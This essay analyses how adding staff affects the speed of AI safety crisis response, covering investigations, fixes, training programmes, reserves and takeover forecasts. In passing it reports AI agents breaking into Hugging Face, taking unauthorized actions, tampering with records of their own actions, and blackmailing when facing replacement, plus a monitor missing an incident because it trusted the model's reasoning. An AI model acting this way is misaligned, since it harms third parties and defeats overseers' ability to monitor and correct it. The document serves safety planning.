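| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | about 30 | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with better reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| More dilemmas like the test, with better reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much material resembling the test. Most of its effect came from having an AI model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. Assigning a hundred newcomers to write more material resembling the test would have helped little, because the team needed a better idea of what to write.

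A more serious problem is that training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits, Kutasov and colleagues report. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't receive it. If a crisis manager told several teams to lower the failure rate on one test each, every team could succeed and leave the model almost as dangerous as before, with tests that no longer reveal the danger.

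Fixes to a model are also hard to keep separate. A programmer can often repair one software module and leave the others alone because the modules connect through fixed interfaces, but training changes the same set of numbers that produces all of a model's behaviour. If one team trains the model to stop when it can't finish a task and another trains it to be more persistent, each fix may pass its own test but undo the other. The company therefore has to test the combined model as if it were new.

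Anthropic faced a conflict like this when it trained Claude Mythos 5, the model in its most serious July incident. It trained one version with tasks that reward the model for accepting that it can't finish, and one without them. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it, and later concluded that removing the tasks was probably a mistake that had made the model more misaligned.

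Teams can still share the search for a fix. Kutasov and colleagues consider trying many variants of a dataset one of the most important parts of their work. With enough computing power, ten people can train ten variants at once, which shortens the search if they already have ten plausible ideas. If they need the result of one experiment to come up with the next idea, they have to wait for it before training another variant.

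### How much time a larger team saves

A simple calculation shows how shareable and serial work combine in a crisis. Suppose reading the logs takes 100 person-days, and agreeing on what happened takes three days regardless of team size. Each fix takes five days to train, 20 person-days to test, and one day to decide whether it is good enough. The first fix fails and the second succeeds. Assume that nobody needs introductory training and that coordination takes no time.

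| Step | Days with 10 people | Days with 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | 10 | 2.5 |
| Agreeing on one account | 3 | 3 |
| Training two fixes in turn | 10 | 10 |
| Testing both fixes | 4 | 1 |
| Deciding after each test | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 18.5 |

Quadrupling the team saves 10.5 days, but a team of any size would need at least 15 days to finish. If the extra 30 people join on day 10, just after the original team has finished reading the logs, they speed up only the testing. That saves three days, which even a short briefing could cancel out.

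The larger team's main advantage is having time to try more fixes if the first ones fail. In six weeks, ten people can try three fixes in turn, and forty people who join at the start can try five. But if the larger team has the cause wrong, developing a new explanation and trying another fix takes 9.5 days, nearly all the time it saved.

Deciding whether to deploy the model takes only one day per round in this example, though it could take much longer. The decision-makers have to weigh the model's usefulness against evidence that may be incomplete, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Other people can prepare evidence for them, but the decision itself can't be divided. More evidence may slow the decision, as the unread sweeps in the METR investigation suggest.

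A company can make the decision more routine by agreeing beforehand on what must be in place. After the July incidents, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic paused some training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which its models run. When a restart depends on finishing a defined engineering job, engineers who join late can make it happen sooner.

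### Routine labour and scarce judgement

Measured in hours of labour, the 2026 cases support the view that most AI safety work is routine, so a company with enough workers could share out most of it. AI models read the transcripts, ran the tests and did much of the checking. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and asked the owner of each one to test and repair it. Reviewers found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, and each had to pass a new review before the company used it again. Because the owners already knew their environments and could work separately, the work resembled the modular projects that suit large teams.

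The opposing view is that the judgement of a few people sets the pace, however much other labour is available. The months before that freeze support this view. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It could easily add more environments and automated monitors, but every environment the monitors flagged still needed a ruling from someone who could tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

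The two views are compatible because one is about the amount of work and the other is about what the work has to wait for. In the example, 15 of the team's days depend on the people who form the account, choose the fixes and approve the result, including the training they have to wait for. A manager should therefore use newcomers first to take routine work off those people. After that, the main way to save time is to need fewer rounds. If the first fix had succeeded, the original ten people would have finished in 21 days, eight days sooner.

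AI agents might supply some of that judgement. In the work Kutasov and colleagues describe, an AI model already drafted the dilemmas and improved the answers, but the researchers decided what kind of example to try. In a crisis, an agent that could make that decision well would save time by reducing the number of training runs, though each run would still take five days.

The investigation at OpenAI gives some reason for doubt. METR believes a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors its AI agents made.

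An AI agent may also be a poor judge of another agent's conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did most of the reading for METR, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. It was also one of the two models involved in the break-in, accounting for about 5 percent of the participating agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. For now, it seems safer to let agents choose experiments whose results people can check than to let them decide whether a model is ready for release.

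### The cost of a wrong all-clear

Some errors in safety work are more harmful than others. If a newcomer reports a danger that isn't there, a veteran loses an hour checking it, but if the newcomer misses a real danger, nobody sees a reason to check. The break-even inequality counts mistakes as extra repair work, which assumes somebody finds them.

People and AI models made several errors of this kind in 2026. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. In METR's investigation, an AI agent preparing a figure missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. An early search for deception also missed agents tampering with the records of their own actions. A later search for tampering found at least 96 successful cases but still missed some.

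Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much work it can take to correct an incomplete search. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so in July it used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff assembling material for METR found that set and, in it, a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

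Checking whether new readers, human or AI, can find known cases again is useful, but four cases are too few for much confidence. If misses are independent, a search that misses 30 percent of serious incidents would still find all four about 24 percent of the time. A manager can estimate the miss rate better by hiding many transcripts of known misbehaviour among those newcomers read.

Double reading also helps. Suppose a veteran misses a dangerous transcript 5 percent of the time and a newcomer 20 percent of the time. If two newcomers read it separately and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time, slightly less often than the veteran. However, double reading halves the number of transcripts they can cover, and two copies of one AI model may miss the same things. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the most serious incident because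 it relied on the model's written reasoning, which treated the situation as having no real stakes. When researchers removed that reasoning from the monitor's input, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake.

A manager can weigh the time that newcomers save against this risk. Let *d* be the number of days they save and *c* the harm from each day of delay. Let *p* be the amount by which they raise the chance of a wrong all-clear, and *H* the harm it would do. Leaving aside their other costs, adding them is worthwhile if

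*dc* > *pH*

Suppose a wrong all-clear would do as much harm as 1,000 days of delay. Newcomers who save ten days are worth adding only if they raise the chance of a wrong all-clear by less than one percentage point. If they save three days, as in the example where they arrive after the log reading, the limit is 0.3 percentage points. The same newcomers could still be well worth adding to patch software or run extra tests, provided a veteran checks their work before anyone relies on it to declare the model safe.

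## Whether trained people and enough time would be available in an AI safety crisis

Even if newcomers could safely share the work, they would have to become useful before the deadline. When events set the deadline, adding people is an exception to Brooks's law if it helps the team finish more by then. That depends on how much the newcomers already know, how soon they can start, and how long the crisis lasts.

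### Two imaginary newcomers

Consider two people who join a team of AI safety experts on the first day of a crisis. Their figures are illustrations, not measurements.

In one example, an engineer who has never worked on AI safety trains for 12 weeks and takes up 30 percent of one expert's time, so the team loses 3.6 expert-weeks of work (an expert-week is what one expert gets done in a week). The engineer then works at half an expert's rate and needs another 3.6/0.5 = 7.2 weeks to make up for the loss. The team breaks even about 19 weeks after the training starts.

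The other is a former member of the team, who needs only a week to catch up. The briefing takes half of one expert's time that week, a loss of 0.5 expert-weeks. The former member then works at 80 percent of an expert's rate and makes up the loss in 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.6 weeks, so the team breaks even after about 1.6 weeks.

The table shows how many expert-weeks each of them adds to the team's output by the deadline, after subtracting the time the expert loses.

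| Length of crisis | Engineer new to the field | Former team member |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| 3 months | −3.1 | +9.1 |
| 1 year | +16.4 | +40.3 |

The engineer sets the team back more in a three-month crisis than in a four-week one, because training takes up an expert's time for almost all of the three months and leaves only one week of useful work. Over a year, the same engineer adds as much as 16 weeks of an expert's work.

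The losses grow with the number of engineers added. If ten experts took on twenty such engineers in a three-month crisis, they would lose 62 of their 130 expert-weeks, almost half. These figures apply only to work that requires knowledge of AI safety, because an engineer who spends the crisis patching ordinary software would need much less training.

They also leave out the time experts spend repartitioning the work. Each expert-week spent on this delays the break-even point by two weeks for the engineer and a week and a quarter for the former member. If repartitioning for the former member took two expert-weeks, even the former member would break even too late to help in a four-week crisis. Giving returning people their old tasks would reduce that risk.

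### Waiting for access

Newcomers can't start learning a confidential system until somebody lets them see it. Suppose they wait *w* weeks, then train for *t* weeks while taking up a share *s* of one expert's time, and afterwards work at a rate *e*. They break even after

*w* + *t*(1 + *s*/*e*)

weeks. Each week of waiting therefore moves the break-even point back by a week.

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency, describes how long this can take. Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six, often closer to a year or more. Setting up computers and accounts normally adds a few weeks.

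| Wait before starting | Engineer breaks even after | Former member breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 3 weeks, for equipment and accounts | 22 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| 3 months, for the quickest federal hiring | 32 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 6 months, for slower hiring or a quick Top Secret clearance | 45 weeks | 28 weeks |

A former member would be no help in a four-week crisis if getting an account took three weeks, or in a three-month crisis if the paperwork took three months.

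A company can hire faster than a government, but its new staff may still have to wait for tools and access. The people Dagenais and colleagues interviewed at IBM sometimes waited up to two months for working tools. Tighter security can lengthen the wait. In 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems, which reduced the damage a stolen account could do. A company with such limits needs a quick way to grant access in an emergency.

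Waiting matters less if newcomers can learn something in the meantime. Suppose the engineer spends the five-week wait for access on training that needs neither confidential material nor an expert's help. Seven weeks of training then remain, and the break-even point comes after about 16 weeks instead of 24. The former member can't save time this way, because most of what they have to learn is what the team has found out since the crisis began.

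### What training programmes supply

Training people before a crisis also means the team handling it has less training to do. Each week of training the engineer completes beforehand brings the break-even point forward by 1.6 weeks. The gain is more than a week because the expert also spends less time teaching during the crisis.

Several programmes prepare people for AI safety work. ARENA runs a short, intensive course in London. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs each fellow with a researcher for a supervised project. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its researchers supervise people from outside the company. The table gives the latest figures for each programme. Its last column uses the four kinds of prior knowledge that can shorten ramp-up: general skill, knowledge of the field, knowledge of the project, and familiarity with the team.

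| Programme | Length | Intake | Outcome | Main knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 27 started and 26 finished, May–June 2026 | 6 had full-time safety jobs at the end | General skill, some knowledge of the field |
| MATS | 12 weeks, from January 2027 | About 120 in summer 2026 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security | Knowledge of the field, general skill |
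| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | More than 200 since early 2025 | More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time | Knowledge of the field, some familiarity with Anthropic's researchers |

ARENA's students can start with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. They then spend a week each on examining the inside of AI models, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and finish with a project. On average, they rated their competence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, the largest gain among the three main subjects. These are self-ratings rather than test results, but even a modest real gain would be useful because running established evaluations is the safety task that newcomers can share most easily.

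If the course replaced five of the imaginary engineer's 12 weeks of training, the break-even point would come after about 11 weeks. In a three-month crisis, the engineer would then add 0.9 expert-weeks to the team's work instead of subtracting 3.1. Five weeks is probably too generous, since an employer still has to teach every recruit its own systems and procedures.

Fellowships give people longer practice on a real research question. In one project Anthropic describes, fellows put 16 AI models into simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when facing replacement. Someone who has built such a simulation would have a head start in reproducing an incident. Another fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. The method became a key part of Anthropic's safeguards,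 so people new to the field can contribute to real defences if they have months to work and close supervision.

According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, Anthropic's fellows mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. A former fellow who joined a crisis team at Anthropic would know the methods and some of the people, but would still have to learn how the company trains, stores and monitors its models.

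None of these programmes could start after a short crisis began and finish in time to help. ARENA's latest course ended more than 17 weeks after applications opened. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 fellowship closed on September 6, 2026, and fellows will finish 31 weeks later, on April 10. A programme could skip most of its selection process in an emergency, but it would still need teachers. MATS had 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and many of the mentors came from the organisations that would be handling a crisis. ARENA uses less expert time, with one head teaching assistant and three others who took turns teaching 26 people.

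### Trained people already have jobs

By spring 2026, MATS had 527 alumni. If about three quarters of them work in the field, around 400 have at least some relevant knowledge. MATS may not be responsible for their careers, since it selects people who were already likely to enter the field. Likewise, all six ARENA students with full-time safety jobs had secured them before the course began. For crisis planning, though, whether these people could come matters more than why they know the field.

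Most trained people could help in a crisis only by leaving other safety work. That may be worthwhile if the other work can wait, but if the crisis affected several companies, they would all want the same people. The better a training programme is at placing its graduates in jobs, the fewer are free to join a reserve.

The people these programmes turn away are a possible source of recruits. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. Some 600 reached the last stage of selection in the experimental research track alone, but MATS made only about 120 offers across all tracks. So at least 480 people in that track passed the earlier screening but were not offered a place. They would need more training than alumni, but a company could start recruiting from such a list instead of advertising to strangers.

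Employees on a company's other teams usually already have the general skill and some of the access. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers in April 2026 shows that a company can move people quickly when it has suitable work for them. If an engineer from another team needs three weeks of training instead of 12, and the other figures stay the same, the engineer breaks even after 4.8 weeks. That is slightly too late for a four-week crisis, but in a three-month crisis the engineer would add about four expert-weeks.

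Former employees know the project better, but their knowledge goes out of date. A researcher who left a year ago has never worked with the models the company has trained since. If catching up takes four weeks instead of one, the former member in the earlier example breaks even after 6.5 weeks. Their access also lapses. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, people working for US government contractors need a new clearance once they have gone more than 24 months without access to classified information. Former employees may also work for a competitor, which has little reason to lend them, and their old employer may not want a competitor's staff on the project.

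### Reserves and the case against them

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes a National AI Reserve Corps to shorten these waits. The corps would recruit specialists from industry, universities and non-profits, arrange their clearances in advance, and run regular joint exercises. In a crisis, the specialists would join the government for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

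The report gives several reasons for a reserve rather than a larger permanent staff. Federal pay limits make it hard to keep hundreds of specialists whom companies also want to hire. AI changes so quickly that the people with the most current knowledge usually work outside government, and the government can't predict exactly which specialists it will need. Obtaining clearances in advance reduces *w* in the break-even formula. Exercises reduce *t* and help the reservists get to know each other.

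A cheaper alternative is for the government to put outside experts on retainer before a crisis, under "zero-hour" contracts. The experts would have no regular hours, but their clearances would already be complete. The government would have to start early, since choosing a contractor under the ordinary rules can take up to two years. Agencies would also need enough expertise of their own to check the contractors' advice.

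The strongest objections concern reservists' ties to their regular employers. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they work for, and federal conflict-of-interest rules could require them to sell those shares to serve for a few weeks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy acknowledges that these restrictions slow recruitment. It suggests barring reservists from particular information or decisions instead, but this may exclude them from the work they are needed for.

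Finding suitable people is a serious problem when one company's model has caused the crisis. That company's employees know the model best, but they have an interest in how the government judges it. Employees of a rival know the field but not the model, and the company that built it may not want them to see its secrets. Reservists from universities or non-profit organisations have fewer conflicts of interest, but they may need more time to learn the system. Clearing people in advance does not remove these difficulties, but an agency could decide beforehand who would be acceptable for a crisis at each company.

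Employers may also refuse to release people when the government needs them, because the same crisis makes their expertise more valuable to the employer. A reserve adds workers to the overall response only if it takes them from work that can wait. Moving a reservist to Washington who would otherwise spend the crisis fixing the same problem at an AI company may give the government better information, but it doesn't increase the number of people working on the problem.

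Less seems to have been published about reserves within AI companies. These companies could apply the same principles by naming people in advance, keeping their access up to date, and having them practise with the safety team. The main objection is the time this takes. Suppose the engineer from another team spends two days every three months learning the safety team's systems, and this cuts the training needed in a crisis from three weeks to one. The engineer gives up 1.6 weeks of ordinary work a year. In a four-week crisis, the engineer then adds 1.2 expert-weeks instead of reducing the team's output by 0.4, an improvement of 1.6.

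Even without counting the experts' time in the practice sessions, the reserve is therefore worthwhile only if a crisis happens about once a year or if work done in a crisis is worth more than ordinary work. Crisis work very likely is worth more, since a company that misses the deadline may have to withdraw its product or leave a dangerous system running. But the calculation is still a reason to keep a small reserve of people who can learn the systems quickly rather than train everyone. Giving many people permanent access would also give intruders more accounts to steal, so a company might prefer to keep the accounts locked until an emergency.

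### How much warning to expect

A company that recruits before a crisis needs some idea of how soon one might come. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He saw meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

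In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI systems much better than humans at almost everything. He thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. His main concern was that AI increasingly does the work of AI research, which could make it improve very quickly. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is urgent to learn whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away.

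If the imaginary engineer starts training on the day of the forecast, the team loses 3.1 expert-weeks if the deadline comes after three months, but gains 3.4 if it comes after six and 16.4 if it comes after 12. If the three dates are equally likely, hiring the engineer at once adds about 5.6 expert-weeks on average. Hiring at once would be a mistake only if an expert-week were worth more than six times as much in the three-month case as in the other two. That is possible, because losing expert time does the most harm when the team has the least of it. If hiring takes three months, the engineer is useful only in the 12-month case.

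Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects more time. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would set off a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research within three years, with computing power held fixed. Erdil accepts that better AI could use the same computers more efficiently, but thinks there is too little evidence that this feedback would last long enough to produce an enormous jump. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of the acceleration above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

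If Erdil is right, there is probably time to train people who know nothing about AI safety today, and some of them could later teach others. MATS is moving to three fellowships a year, so it could run nearly forty more before 2040. But even if a crisis is years away, that is not a good reason to postpone hiring, because waiting would mainly save salaries. The engineer makes up for the training in about 19 weeks of ordinary safety work, whether or not a crisis comes, and is then ready if one comes early.

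The choice of forecast therefore affects whom to add more than when to add them. If there may be only three months, the best candidates are former members and colleagues who already have access, and taking on many beginners would be risky. If there are probably years, beginners are worth training, and the number of mentors limits how many a programme can take. Since nobody knows which forecast is right, a company could arrange immediately for former staff to return and take on beginners at a rate that leaves most of its experts' time free.

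Both forecasts concern superintelligence, but a crisis can happen without it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent. A manager who accepts Erdil's date for full automation should still expect incidents well before 2040.

If AI agents soon carry out most research, as in Christiano's scenario, an engineer who works at half an expert's rate may add little to what the agents produce. Someone who can tell whether the agents' results are trustworthy would be more valuable, but that judgement usually takes longer to learn than running experiments. According to Patel, Christiano sees no current approach to alignment with better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI will solve the problem during its own rapid improvement. Experts would then have to check an unfamiliar solution in very little time, so they would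 be poorly placed to teach beginners.

### When a crisis lasts longer than expected

McConnell argues that late projects usually have more time left than their managers think, and the same may be true of some crises. METR's investigation at OpenAI took longer than planned, and Anthropic had to replace its first explanation of its July incidents.

Suppose a manager expects a crisis to last four weeks, but it lasts 26. An engineer new to the field would have added 3.4 expert-weeks by joining on the first day, but one who needs the same training and joins at the end of week 7 or later will not break even before the crisis ends. If the manager thinks the crisis will last either four weeks or 26, adding the engineer at the start increases expected output as long as the chance of the longer crisis is above about 26 percent. Technical teams often underestimate their remaining work, so that threshold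 is not high.

This reasoning works only if the team can keep working past its planned date. A company that has paused a model can usually extend the pause, though it loses money and perhaps customers. But it can't postpone a rival's release of a similar model or thieves' use of a stolen one. Either may happen sooner than expected, since Christiano doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice in time that things are going wrong.

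Newcomers who would be too slow to help with alignment research might still help give the people doing it more time. Patel reports that Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Without that protection, Christiano fears, a company that delays a dangerous model for safety reasons may have it stolen. With little training, ordinary engineers could help with much of the security work that such a pause requires.

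People who arrive too late to help in one crisis may be ready for the next. If the imaginary engineer had joined an AI company in mid-July 2026, training would have lasted until early October and the break-even point would have come at the end of November. The engineer would have been a burden during the August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but fully trained when Anthropic reported further incidents on October 9.
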